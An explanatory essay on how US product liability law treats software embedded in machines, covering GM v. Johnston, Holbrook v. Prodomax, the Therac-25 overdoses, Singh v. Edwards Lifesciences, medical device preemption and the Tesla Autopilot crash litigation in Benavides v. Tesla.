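# Software inside cars and medical devices under product liability law, and what it implies for AI

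## Why is software inside a car or a medical device treated as part of the product?

Under product liability law, makers and sellers of defective goods pay for the injuries those goods cause. Software now controls the brakes of cars, the output of radiation machines and the movements of factory robots. When it fails and injures someone, that person usually sues the company that made the machine. In the United States, the two sides then argue over whether the machine was defective and whether the defect caused the harm, but rarely over whether the machine is a product. Courts have recently had to consider whether chatbots and apps are products at all, since they reach users without being built into a machine. The older law concerns embedded software, which is built into a physical machine and sold with it as part of how the machine works.

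On August 12, 1987, Ford Lewis drove a Chevrolet pickup he had bought two days earlier into an intersection in Marengo County, Alabama. By his account, the engine stalled and would not restart. A tractor-trailer loaded with logs struck the pickup, injuring Lewis and killing his seven-year-old grandson, Bart Griffin. Lewis and the boy's mother sued General Motors, and the Supreme Court of Alabama decided the company's appeal in *General Motors Corp. v. Johnston* (1992). The case involved a programmable read-only memory chip, or PROM, in the electronic module that controlled the fuel supply. When the driver pressed the accelerator, a sensor signalled the module, and the memory programmed into the chip relayed the command to the engine. GM programmed the chip with calibrations for each model of engine. The family blamed the chip and its calibrations for the stall, but in their claim they called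 the pickup truck defective.

GM maintained that the truck and the chip had no defect, that the engine was running, and that Lewis had driven carelessly into the intersection. Each side called a mechanical engineer, and the two disagreed about whether damage to the engine fan showed that it had been turning at impact. The jury believed the family and awarded Lewis $75,000 and the boy's mother $15 million in punitive damages, which the Supreme Court of Alabama cut to $7.5 million. On appeal, GM challenged an expert's testimony, the admission of its internal reports of stalling engines, the conduct of the family's lawyer and the size of the punitive award. It did not argue that a fault in programming falls outside product liability.

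### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, makers and sellers are liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if they took reasonable care. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by testing a program badly or leaving a serious bug uncorrected. Levy and Bell (1990), in *Software Product Liability*, an early guide for software vendors, describe that proof as difficult and expensive. Strict liability can extend to everyone in the chain of distribution. It generally covers personal injury and property damage, but leaves lost profits to contract law. The plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused the injury.

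*Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars* (Rustad, 2023) traces strict product liability to a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who argued that responsibility should fall where it would most effectively reduce the hazards of defective products. The same court adopted the idea in 1963 in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case in which a home power tool threw a piece of wood at the man using it. The principle then entered section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, and most states adopted it from there.

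A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often cite Restatements, but the rules in them bind a court only where that state's law has adopted them. The 1998 products liability volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* replaced section 402A and sorted defects into three kinds. Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks, reproduces the definitions.

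A manufacturing defect occurs when one unit departs from the maker's intended design, and the maker is liable for it even after taking all possible care. Rustad borrows a software example from the Brookings Institution, in which a carmaker that normally installs well-tested braking software accidentally ships a single car with a flawed prototype version. Such accidents should be rare, because code can be copied almost perfectly. A bug is normally in every car that runs the program, which makes it a design defect, meaning a danger in the intended design itself. The third kind of defect is failure to warn, which means that warnings or instructions are missing or inadequate. The Alabama family also complained of a failure to warn. They said that GM knew of the stalling and told its dealers to fit a redesigned chip for customers who complained, but told other owners nothing.

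Design defects are the hardest to define because there is no correctly made unit to compare with the faulty one. American courts use two tests, and states differ over which one applies and whether a plaintiff may rely on either one. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe.

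The stalled pickup shows how the tests apply to software, although Alabama has its own doctrine, the Extended Manufacturer's Liability Doctrine, which mixes negligence with strict liability. An ordinary buyer expects a two-day-old truck to keep running through an intersection, even without knowing that it contains a memory chip. A risk-utility argument would start from the redesigned chip, which the trial judge estimated would cost about $70 per vehicle to fit, or some $42 million for the roughly 600,000 trucks sold. Even with that argument, the family still had to persuade the jury that the chip had stopped the engine.

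The risk-utility test also brings back much of the inquiry into reasonable care that strict liability was supposed to remove. Asking whether a reasonable alternative design existed is close to asking whether the maker designed the product with reasonable care, and Rustad describes the Restatement's rule on warnings as negligence-like too. Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, the kind that software has least often. For most faults in code, strict liability therefore differs less from negligence in practice than the names suggest, especially in states that require proof of an alternative design.

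### From the machine to its code

Under section 19 of the Third Restatement, a product is "tangible personal property" that someone supplies commercially for other people to use or consume. Personal property means movable things, as opposed to land. Real property and electricity can also qualify when they are distributed and used in ways sufficiently like tangible goods. Services, even commercial ones, do not qualify, and neither do human blood and tissue. Bexis, in a fifty-state survey for a blog by defence lawyers in drug and device cases, reads the section as limiting products to physical things. According to a comment on the section, courts were right to refuse strict liability when the plaintiff's complaint was about information rather than the object carrying it.

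Code by itself fits that definition badly. Inside a car it hardly has to, and the reasoning runs in four steps.

1. The car meets the definition. It is tangible, it is movable, and a company sells it for use.
2. A product includes its components, the parts built into it, whose defects count as defects of the whole. Some legislatures have written this down: Michigan's statute extends "product" to "any and all component parts", and Arizona's definition also mentions component parts.
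3. Code that decides how the machine behaves is part of the machine's design. An engineer can regulate the flow of fuel with a mechanical linkage or with values stored in a chip, and has made a design choice either way.
4. A fault in the code is therefore a fault in the car.

Steps two and three reach the same conclusion separately. If a lawyer calls the code a component, the other side can reply that a component must be a tangible thing and code is not. Calling the code part of the design avoids that objection, because it treats the code as a characteristic of the car, like the height of its centre of gravity.

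*General Motors v. Johnston* is consistent with all four steps but does not establish any of them. Bexis observes that the court let stand a finding that the chip was defective but did not discuss whether the chip was a product. The chip was also a physical object that a mechanic could replace, so no one had to consider the calibrations separately from the chip that stored them.

In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021), a federal judge in the Western District of Michigan did have to separate the software from the machinery. Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a plant that made trailer hitch assemblies. Prodomax had turned another supplier's robots into an automated line of six zones with retractable walls between them. A programmable logic controller, essentially a computer, controlled when and how the robots moved. When a worker opened a door to a zone, the controller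 shut down only that zone. In July 2015, Holbrook climbed over a lowered wall into a zone that still had power. The sensors there apparently registered a fixture as empty when it already held a part. A robot from the neighbouring zone reached in with another part and crushed her head, killing her. Within hours, the line was reprogrammed so that opening any door stopped all of it.

Her husband, acting for her estate, argued that the line should have worked that way from the start and that the companies had been negligent in programming it otherwise. Surprisingly, the defendants argued that the programming was a product, and the estate denied it. They took these positions because, under Michigan's statute, a product liability claim rules out a separate claim for ordinary negligence on the same facts and caps damages unless the defendant was grossly negligent.

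Judge Hala Jarbou sided with the defendants on two alternative grounds. First, she reasoned that the assembly line was a product and the programming an essential part of it, since the robots would not have moved together without it. She also consulted dictionaries from around 1995, when the legislature adopted its definition, and one included things produced by "intellectual effort". She concluded that the programming was either a product itself or a component of one, and she did not need to decide which. Second, Michigan's statute covers claims about design, and the programming determined how the line functioned, so it "need not qualify as a product itself." It did not matter that the programmers had finished their work after the line was installed in the plant.

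The estate had relied on the definition of a product in section 19 of the Restatement. The judge found no Michigan decision adopting that definition and declined to follow it, noting that the state's wording about component parts was broader. She also rejected an argument that Prodomax had supplied a service. Prodomax asked her to dismiss the product claims because Holbrook had misused the line, but she refused because the company had put up the walls to stop people from climbing between zones. She had decided that product liability law governed the line, but not whether the line was defective.

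*Holbrook* is a single trial judge's ruling on an unusually broad statute, which may limit its reach. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), a law firm's commentary, reads it as holding that software is a product and suggests that it may be an outlier. Alexander and Stegmaier, two lawyers who discussed the case on the same blog as Bexis, think it is the first decision to recognise software as a product under state product liability law, but they add that the judge never squarely ruled that the programming alone was one. Their narrower reading fits the judge's either-or reasoning better. Of the two grounds, the design ground is easier to apply in other states, because a claim about the design of a machine is ordinary product liability in any state.

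Commercial law draws a similar line. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that the states enact with local variations, and its Article 9 governs loans secured on property, not injury claims. It has to settle whether a lender with a claim on a machine also has a claim on the program inside. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 9-102* defines "goods" to include a computer program embedded in goods if people customarily consider the program part of the goods, or if whoever becomes the owner of the goods acquires a right to use the program with them. The definition excludes a program embedded in goods that are only its storage medium, such as a disc. Other software is a "general intangible", a residual class of property, so code that counts as goods in an engine controller can be a general intangible when it is on a disc.

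Drafters of related statutes had trouble separating embedded software from other software. *The Problem of Embedded Software in UCITA*, by Koopman and Kaner, describes the meetings around 2000 on a proposed act for software contracts and on a revision of the Uniform Commercial Code's rules for sales. Nearly everyone there agreed that the program controlling a car's fuel injectors belonged with the car. But the proposed act defined "computer" so broadly that the term covered a fuel injection controller, and software inside a computer did not get the treatment meant for embedded software. Koopman and Kaner feared that a carmaker could choose the more favourable law simply by selling the chip under a second contract. This would help the carmaker less in an injury case, where the victim may be a passenger who never signed a contract. Levy and Bell point out that contract terms give a vendor little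 protection against injured third parties.

An injured person can bring a product liability claim against the maker of the whole machine over a fault in its code and try to prove the defect. No defendant in these cases argued otherwise. The plaintiff in *Scott v. White Trucks*, a federal appeal decided in 1983, alleged defects in the software of a truck's anti-lock brakes, and decades later *Benavides v. Tesla* went to trial as a case about a car. But the rule rests more on the absence of challenges than on holdings, and courts have not decided a point that nobody asked them to decide. That absence is still some evidence for the rule, because defendants with good lawyers and millions of dollars at stake do not usually pass over a winning argument. GM would have gained nothing by showing that its calibrations were intangible, since the family would still have had a truck that stalled.

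### Firms that write only the code

The law is much less certain when a separate firm wrote the software and sold no machine, though the rules on component suppliers give a partial answer. According to a National Law Review article on a switch that deactivated a car's cruise control, a component maker is not liable for a defect in the finished product unless the component itself is defective or dangerous, or the maker assembled the product or took a substantial part in integrating the component into it. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court accepted section 5 of the Third Restatement as an accurate statement of this doctrine. The Florida Bar quotes a commentator who found that courts regularly release suppliers whose parts were sound and who had no control over the final design.

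Under this doctrine, a supplier of braking software could be held liable if its code was defective, but not if a carmaker had used sound code badly. The doctrine applies only if the code counts as a product when the supplier sells it. The injured person could not use the design route, because the supplier did not design the car. They would have to use the component route and answer the objection that software is not tangible.

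Alexander and Stegmaier assert that software supplied for products is "almost never considered a component of the product", and that the people who write it do not build it to product standards. They warn that treating software as a product would subject it to strict liability, although the law has judged the people it replaces, such as drivers and readers of X-rays, by reasonable care. They also expect plaintiffs to cite the ease of changing code as evidence that a safer alternative was available, and the new programming within hours of Holbrook's death could be used that way. They write from the defence side, and their remark about components is hard to reconcile with *Holbrook*, where the judge called the programming "surely" a component. The remark is more believable as a description of how software firms see their own work than as a description of the law, and it does not affect the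 liability of the company that sells the finished machine.

Academics lean the other way, but they don't claim that the law has already changed. Rustad proposes a reform that would make the firms that supply code for driverless cars strictly liable for dangerous defects in it, partly because they now use licence terms to disclaim warranties and cap damages. He acknowledged, in a sentence that Bexis quotes, that no reported case had held a software manufacturer strictly liable for defects in its software. Thirty years earlier, Levy and Bell had found very few cases and courts reluctant to apply strict liability to software.

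With replacement parts, liability can depend on who sold the code. Koopman and Kaner describe a company called Turbo City that sold upgraded engine computers and chips for early-1980s Corvettes without the carmaker's involvement. Suppose one of those chips stalled an engine and the driver was injured. *Disassembling Assembler Liability* (2019) explains that most courts do not hold the maker of an assembled product strictly liable for the design of a replacement part that it did not make, sell or distribute, even one identical to the original, although the highest courts of Maryland, New York and California have departed from that rule in asbestos cases. The driver would therefore probably have to sue the seller of the chip, which is at least a tangible object. If the seller had instead delivered the same program by download, into the rewritable memory that engine controllers already had by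 2000, the only tangible object would be a car that another company made.

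## What did the Therac-25 accidents and later medical device cases settle?

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, sold the machine and its software together, so injured patients did not have to pursue a separate software firm. AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they are known to have given six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced the history together from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the suits, according to *Fatal Dose*, a magazine account by Rose (1994).

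The Therac-25 had two modes. For shallow tumours it fired a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper ones it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a metal cone that evened out the beam. The cone absorbed so much energy that X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron mode did. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In a third position, it held a mirror and a lamp, which operators used in place of the beam to aim the machine at the patient. The main danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

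A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. Leveson and Turner caution that nobody can establish the exact doses, but they report these estimates:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of her cancer in November |
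| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but below the 1987 dose | Survived with minor disability and scarring |
| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Died three weeks later |
| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill with cancer |

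### The two software faults

The first Tyler patient was prescribed 180 rads of electrons and received an estimated dose roughly 90 to 140 times as large. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then changed it to "e" for electron. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. The overdose had overloaded the radiation detectors, so the screen showed far too small a dose. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged.

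Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from AECL's description to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices:

1. The operator entered "x" and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that she had finished entering data.
2. One routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
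3. The routine was meant to keep checking for changes to the prescription during those seconds. Because of a coding error, it stopped checking after the first of several short delays.
4. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over. The screen showed the correction, and a different routine moved the turntable to the electron position.
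5. The beam settings were still those for X-rays. The program had no check that compared them with the position of the turntable, so it allowed the treatment to start.

The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how quickly he had to type.

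The 1987 Yakima accident had a different cause. An operator had put the turntable in the aiming position. While the machine waited for the "set" command to prepare for treatment, a test routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a stored number each time. The program checked the turntable's position only if that number was not zero. But the number occupied a single byte, which can hold nothing higher than 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command just as this happened. The beam came on at full energy with neither the X-ray target nor the spreading magnets in place, and a patient who should have received 86 rads in total received thousands. AECL corrected the error by making the routine store a fixed number instead of adding one each time.

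Nobody established which errors caused the other three accidents. AECL attributed the Hamilton accident to a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. Leveson and Turner think a software error is more likely, possibly the one later found at Yakima.

### Why the whole machine was at fault

An earlier AECL machine, the Therac-20, contained the Tyler error too. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it. After hearing about Tyler, he traced the blown fuses to the way students edited the settings. The error injured no one there because the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it relied on software for much of that protection and chose not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. The company's 1983 safety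 analysis apparently left out software errors.

The correction therefore went well beyond the two errors. In February 1987 the FDA told AECL that it also had to add a hardware interlock, which would physically prevent the beam from starting with the turntable out of position. Leveson and Turner explain that AECL also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software was doing. Rose reports that when physicists at Yakima reloaded the old software that autumn and disconnected the other safety mechanisms one by one, the new circuit still shut the machine down.

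For a product liability claim, the Therac-20 is unusually good evidence of a reasonable alternative design, because the same company had already built and sold it. A patient could also have pointed to the interlock missing from the Therac-25 without knowing which line of code had failed. This would have mattered most to the three patients whose accidents nobody fully explained. Leveson and Turner, as engineers, similarly consider it nearly useless to blame such an accident on a software error alone, because complex software will always contain another one.

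### Is a bug a manufacturing defect or a design defect?

Every Therac-25 running the same program had the same errors, which would normally make them design defects. Turner later questioned that classification. Turner and Richardson (1999) point out in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability* that the classification matters a great deal, because liability is truly strict only for manufacturing defects.

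Turner and Richardson argue that some bugs are manufacturing defects because the Restatement defines such a defect as a departure from the intended design. A programmer who makes a mistake in carrying out the designer's plan has departed from it. As with traditional manufacturing defects, nobody chose the mistake or knew about it before the accident, and the user could do nothing to avoid it. Turner and Richardson call this kind of coding error a "generic manufacturing defect" because it appears in every copy. The counter at Yakima fits the description well, since it is hard to believe that anyone meant the program to skip every 256th check.

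Some writers, however, hold that the only manufacturing in software is compiling and copying the program, so only a bad copy can have a manufacturing defect. Manufacturing defects in code are also hard to prove. Courts identify them by comparing the faulty unit with its specifications or with other units, but software specifications are often incomplete or ambiguous, and comparing units doesn't help when they all share the error. Programmers also make design decisions while writing code, so it is difficult to tell afterwards whether a flaw was a coding mistake or a design choice. Turner and Richardson accept these difficulties and conclude that no method reliably separates manufacturing defects from design defects in code.

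But they are uneasy about judging all software by negligence, because a manufacturer could then escape strict liability for inadvertent errors by moving safety functions from hardware into code. They also mention a student's suggestion that a company could write specifications so vague that almost any program would satisfy them.

In a trial over the Therac-25, a design defect would probably have been easier to argue than a manufacturing defect, because leaving out the interlocks was a deliberate choice. Arguing a manufacturing defect would have meant comparing the code with its specifications. There may have been little to compare it with, since an FDA reviewer complained of an apparent lack of documentation for the specifications. The manufacturing argument is more useful to patients under the 1998 Restatement, which makes a design defect in a prescription medical device harder to prove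 but keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects.

### How the Therac-25 lawsuits ended

The Marietta patient, a 61-year-old manicurist named Katie Yarborough, sued AECL and the hospital in the autumn of 1985. Rose dates the suit to October, while Leveson and Turner also give a filing date of November 13. Her lawyer, Bill Bird, told Rose that AECL had given few answers to his written questions, so he filed notice that he would question its staff under oath. "At that point they settled," he said. The family of the man who died after the 1987 Yakima accident also sued, and that case settled out of court. He already had terminal cancer, and they claimed the overdose had shortened his life and caused needless suffering.

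At least one suit followed the Tyler accidents. AECL's quality control manager testified in it that the company had found a problem with the "cursor up" key at two clinics in 1985 and believed it had fixed the problem. Leveson and Turner could not tell whether this was related to the Tyler error. In one of the Therac-25 suits, lawyers wanted to question the programmer, who had written the software alone and left AECL in 1986, but the case settled before they could reach him. None of the AECL employees they questioned could describe his education or experience.

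As a result, the best-known case of injury by software produced no court ruling on whether the program was a product or whether it was defective. The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and again in February 1987. It acted under a federal radiation safety law that required AECL to notify its customers and correct the machine. The FDA's declarations did not determine whether patients were entitled to compensation.

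Patients sued AECL, the company that made the Therac-25, and it paid to settle. The settlements do not show which arguments AECL would have lost in court, since a company may settle to avoid publicity or an unpredictable jury. Turner knew these lawsuits well, and in 1999 he and Richardson still wrote that strict product liability had "yet to be applied to software products".

### Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences

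A later medical device case did reach a jury. In October 2004, Paramjit Singh had a fairly routine heart bypass operation in Everett, Washington. A heart monitor made by Edwards Lifesciences malfunctioned and turned off its own fail-safe devices, and a catheter inside Singh's heart overheated and destroyed the heart. A mechanical device kept him alive for eleven weeks until he received a transplant. The anti-rejection drugs then gave him blood cancer.

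The fault was in a piece of software called Layout 6. The Court of Appeals of Washington recounted in *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp* (2009) that Edwards had written it for an earlier model and later abandoned it, but never removed it. The company's principal software designer recorded the bug in a memorandum in July 1998, yet monitors released in 2000 still contained the code. In October 2002, a catheter caught fire during an operation in Japan, just after the surgical team had taken it out of the patient. Edwards again traced the overheating to Layout 6. It decided against a recall or a warning and deleted the code only from monitors that came in for repair. Three of the Everett hospital's eleven monitors had been through repair, and Singh's surgeons used one of the other eight.

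Before the trial, Edwards admitted that Layout 6 had helped cause the injury and that it owed Singh compensation, but it argued that the hospital shared the blame for using a defective cable with one prong less than a millimetre too short. The jury assigned 99.9 percent of the fault to Edwards and 0.1 percent to the hospital. It awarded the Singh family $31.75 million in compensation and Singh $8.35 million in punitive damages. HeraldNet's *$40 million verdict for burned heart may be largest in Snohomish County* (2008) gives the total as $40.1 million. The hospital, which had made its own claims against Edwards, received $210,000 in compensation and $100,000 in punitive damages.

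Edwards appealed mainly against the punitive damages, which Washington does not normally allow. The appeal judges upheld them under California law, because Edwards had its headquarters in California and had decided there not to warn anyone. Edwards also objected to how the trial had mixed evidence on different issues and to a jury instruction on insurance. It did not dispute on appeal that Layout 6 was a product, and the judges described the monitor itself as defective.

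*Singh* is better evidence than the Therac-25 settlements because Edwards made its admissions in public and then fought over the money through an appeal. But one company's admission does not bind others, and the court never had to decide whether software is a product.

The case also shows why how a bug is classified may matter less than it first appears. Layout 6 began as an oversight, which resembles a manufacturing defect. But from 1998 Edwards knew about it and kept selling monitors that contained it, which looks more like a design choice. The three repaired monitors showed that a safer version was possible. Whichever label applied, Edwards had also failed to warn hospitals, and the judges noted that with a warning the surgeons could have used one of the repaired monitors.

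### When federal approval blocks a claim

A patient clearly injured by a defective medical device can still lose a lawsuit, because federal law can displace claims under state law, a rule called preemption. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Whether this blocks a lawsuit depends largely on how the device reached the market.

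The most demanding route is premarket approval, in which the FDA examines whether the device itself is safe and effective. A quicker route, called 510(k), requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for 510(k).

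Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The lead had entered the market through 510(k). Medtronic argued that federal law barred her claims for negligence and strict liability, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that a 510(k) finding of equivalence does not require a device to have any particular design, so a state-law claim about the design does not conflict with a federal requirement.

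Twelve years later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), because the device had premarket approval. A Medtronic balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres, two more than the label allowed. No jury ever decided whether the doctor, the catheter or both were to blame. The Court held that premarket approval does impose requirements on the particular device, since the manufacturer must make it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. A verdict that New York law required a safer catheter would have added to those requirements. Federal law does not block "parallel" claims, in which the state-law duty matches a federal one that the manufacturer broke, but the Court declined to consider whether the Riegels' suit raised any.

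Preemption protects relatively few devices, though they include some of the most dangerous. In 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices through 510(k) premarket notification and gave premarket approval to only 32. The Therac-25 had needed only a premarket notification, which *Lohr* later held did not block a claim. For software in a device with premarket approval, *Riegel* weakens the otherwise attractive argument for plaintiffs that the manufacturer could easily have changed the code, because the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any design change that affects safety.

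A court that dismisses a suit as preempted by federal law has not decided that the device was safe or that its software was not a product. The catheter in Riegel was a physical object that a company had made and sold, so nobody needed to discuss whether it was a product.

### Software in a device and software as a device

Regulators distinguish between software in a medical device, such as the programs in the Therac-25 and the Edwards monitor, and software as a medical device. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, defined the second category in 2013 as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. One example is a program that runs on an ordinary hospital computer and checks scans for tumours.

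The FDA regulates both groups. Its 2023 guidance on applications to market a device covers them together as "device software functions" and focuses mainly on what the software does and how much harm it could cause. Congress removed some functions from the federal definition of a device in 2016, including administrative software and certain tools that support doctors' decisions.

A plaintiff could cite this federal definition as a sign that the program is more than information, although it does not decide whether software is a product under state law. The definition can also help a defendant, because the preemption clause applies to any "device intended for human use". A company whose standalone program had premarket approval could rely on *Riegel* to have a claim dismissed before the court decided whether the program was a product.

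## What did the Tesla Autopilot cases decide, if not whether the car was a product?

In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* found Toyota liable for a crash that the plaintiffs blamed on the software in a 2005 Camry. Jean Bookout said the car had accelerated on its own. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, one of the plaintiffs' software experts who had examined the source code, testified that a small corruption of the computer's memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle and leave it open. Toyota blamed driver error. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

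Lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot are mostly about the company's deliberate choices. Autopilot is driver-assistance software that steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver must keep watching and remains responsible. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first Autopilot case to end in a verdict against the company, and the plaintiffs won without identifying a coding error. They mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to check that they were watching.

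### The crash in Key Largo

Judge Beth Bloom set out the evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S home to Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on Card Sound Road, but McGee overrode the cruise control by pressing the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

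The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning. It drove through the intersection and pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, including once on that day's drive. Each lockout, which Tesla called a "strikeout", lasted only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive, which McGee often did. He knew he was responsible for the car, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot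 as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

### The claims that went to trial

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for design defect, failure to warn, manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation (carelessly making false statements). They also sued McGee, who settled separately. In June 2025, Bloom threw out the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims (Fortune, 2025).

On the manufacturing claim, the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from its intended design. They asked Bloom to let the claim proceed anyway, arguing that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects and that experts had not yet worked out how to classify them. In 1999, Turner and Richardson had made a similar argument about coding errors. Bloom rejected the plaintiffs' argument, holding that a manufacturing defect arises when something goes wrong in making a particular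 unit, whereas the plaintiffs were complaining about the whole line of cars.

Tesla's defense to the design claim was that McGee alone had caused the crash. Bloom answered that an injury can have several legal causes if each is substantial. The plaintiffs' two experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, had testified that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and Bloom left it to the jury to decide whether they were right.

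Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn anyone about driving without looking at the road, since every driver knows the danger. Bloom thought the question was instead whether drivers knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She noted that the name could mislead them and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called the system safer than human drivers. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so she treated them as instructions rather than warnings. The owner's manual did mention death, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, a driver's failure to read the manual usually defeats a claim about warnings. Bloom let the claim go ahead because a jury could find that Tesla had made the manual, which was available only on the touchscreen, too hard to reach.

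### Three theories of design defect

In August 2025 the jury found for the plaintiffs. Tesla (2025) then filed a motion asking Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. The motion relied heavily on a Florida statute that requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made, not when the injury occurred. Florida uses both the consumer-expectation test and the risk-utility test for design defects, and Tesla argued that the Model S passed both.

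The plaintiffs' first theory was that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions in which it was designed to work. They said Tesla should have used geofencing, which blocks a feature based on the car's location. Tesla said in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still activate the system on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

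Tesla replied that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver. It said that of the more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. The Cadillac relied on maps and let drivers take their hands off the wheel, while Tesla's system used cameras to follow lane markings and required drivers to hold the wheel. Tesla added that McGee knew the road and its stop sign well and would have driven just as recklessly without Autopilot.

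Both sides can use the Cadillac, because a feature found on one model is weak evidence of what ordinary buyers expected but does show that a carmaker could build an alternative. Causation was the harder problem for the plaintiffs, because their own experts accepted that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator. They had to argue that he would have paid more attention if he had not been relying on the car.

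The plaintiffs' second theory was that Tesla monitored drivers badly. The car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and some owners got around this by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. The plaintiffs proposed a camera facing the driver, and one of their experts said a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

Tesla replied that only four cars used such cameras in 2019 and that sensing hands on the wheel was the best industry practice. It pointed out that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last twenty seconds and called him reckless rather than complacent. But he was looking for his phone during those seconds, which supports the plaintiffs' point that having hands on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. Tesla could also have lengthened the lockout without installing a camera. The National Highway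 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later found that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla carried out a recall. Tesla objected that the finding came five years after the crash.

The third theory was that the car should have warned McGee or braked, because it had detected the Tahoe. Tesla answered that automatic braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that no car on the market could have prevented this crash. It said the detection came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not control the brakes. Tesla also argued that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, and that a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. It noted that McGee had his foot on the accelerator as well.

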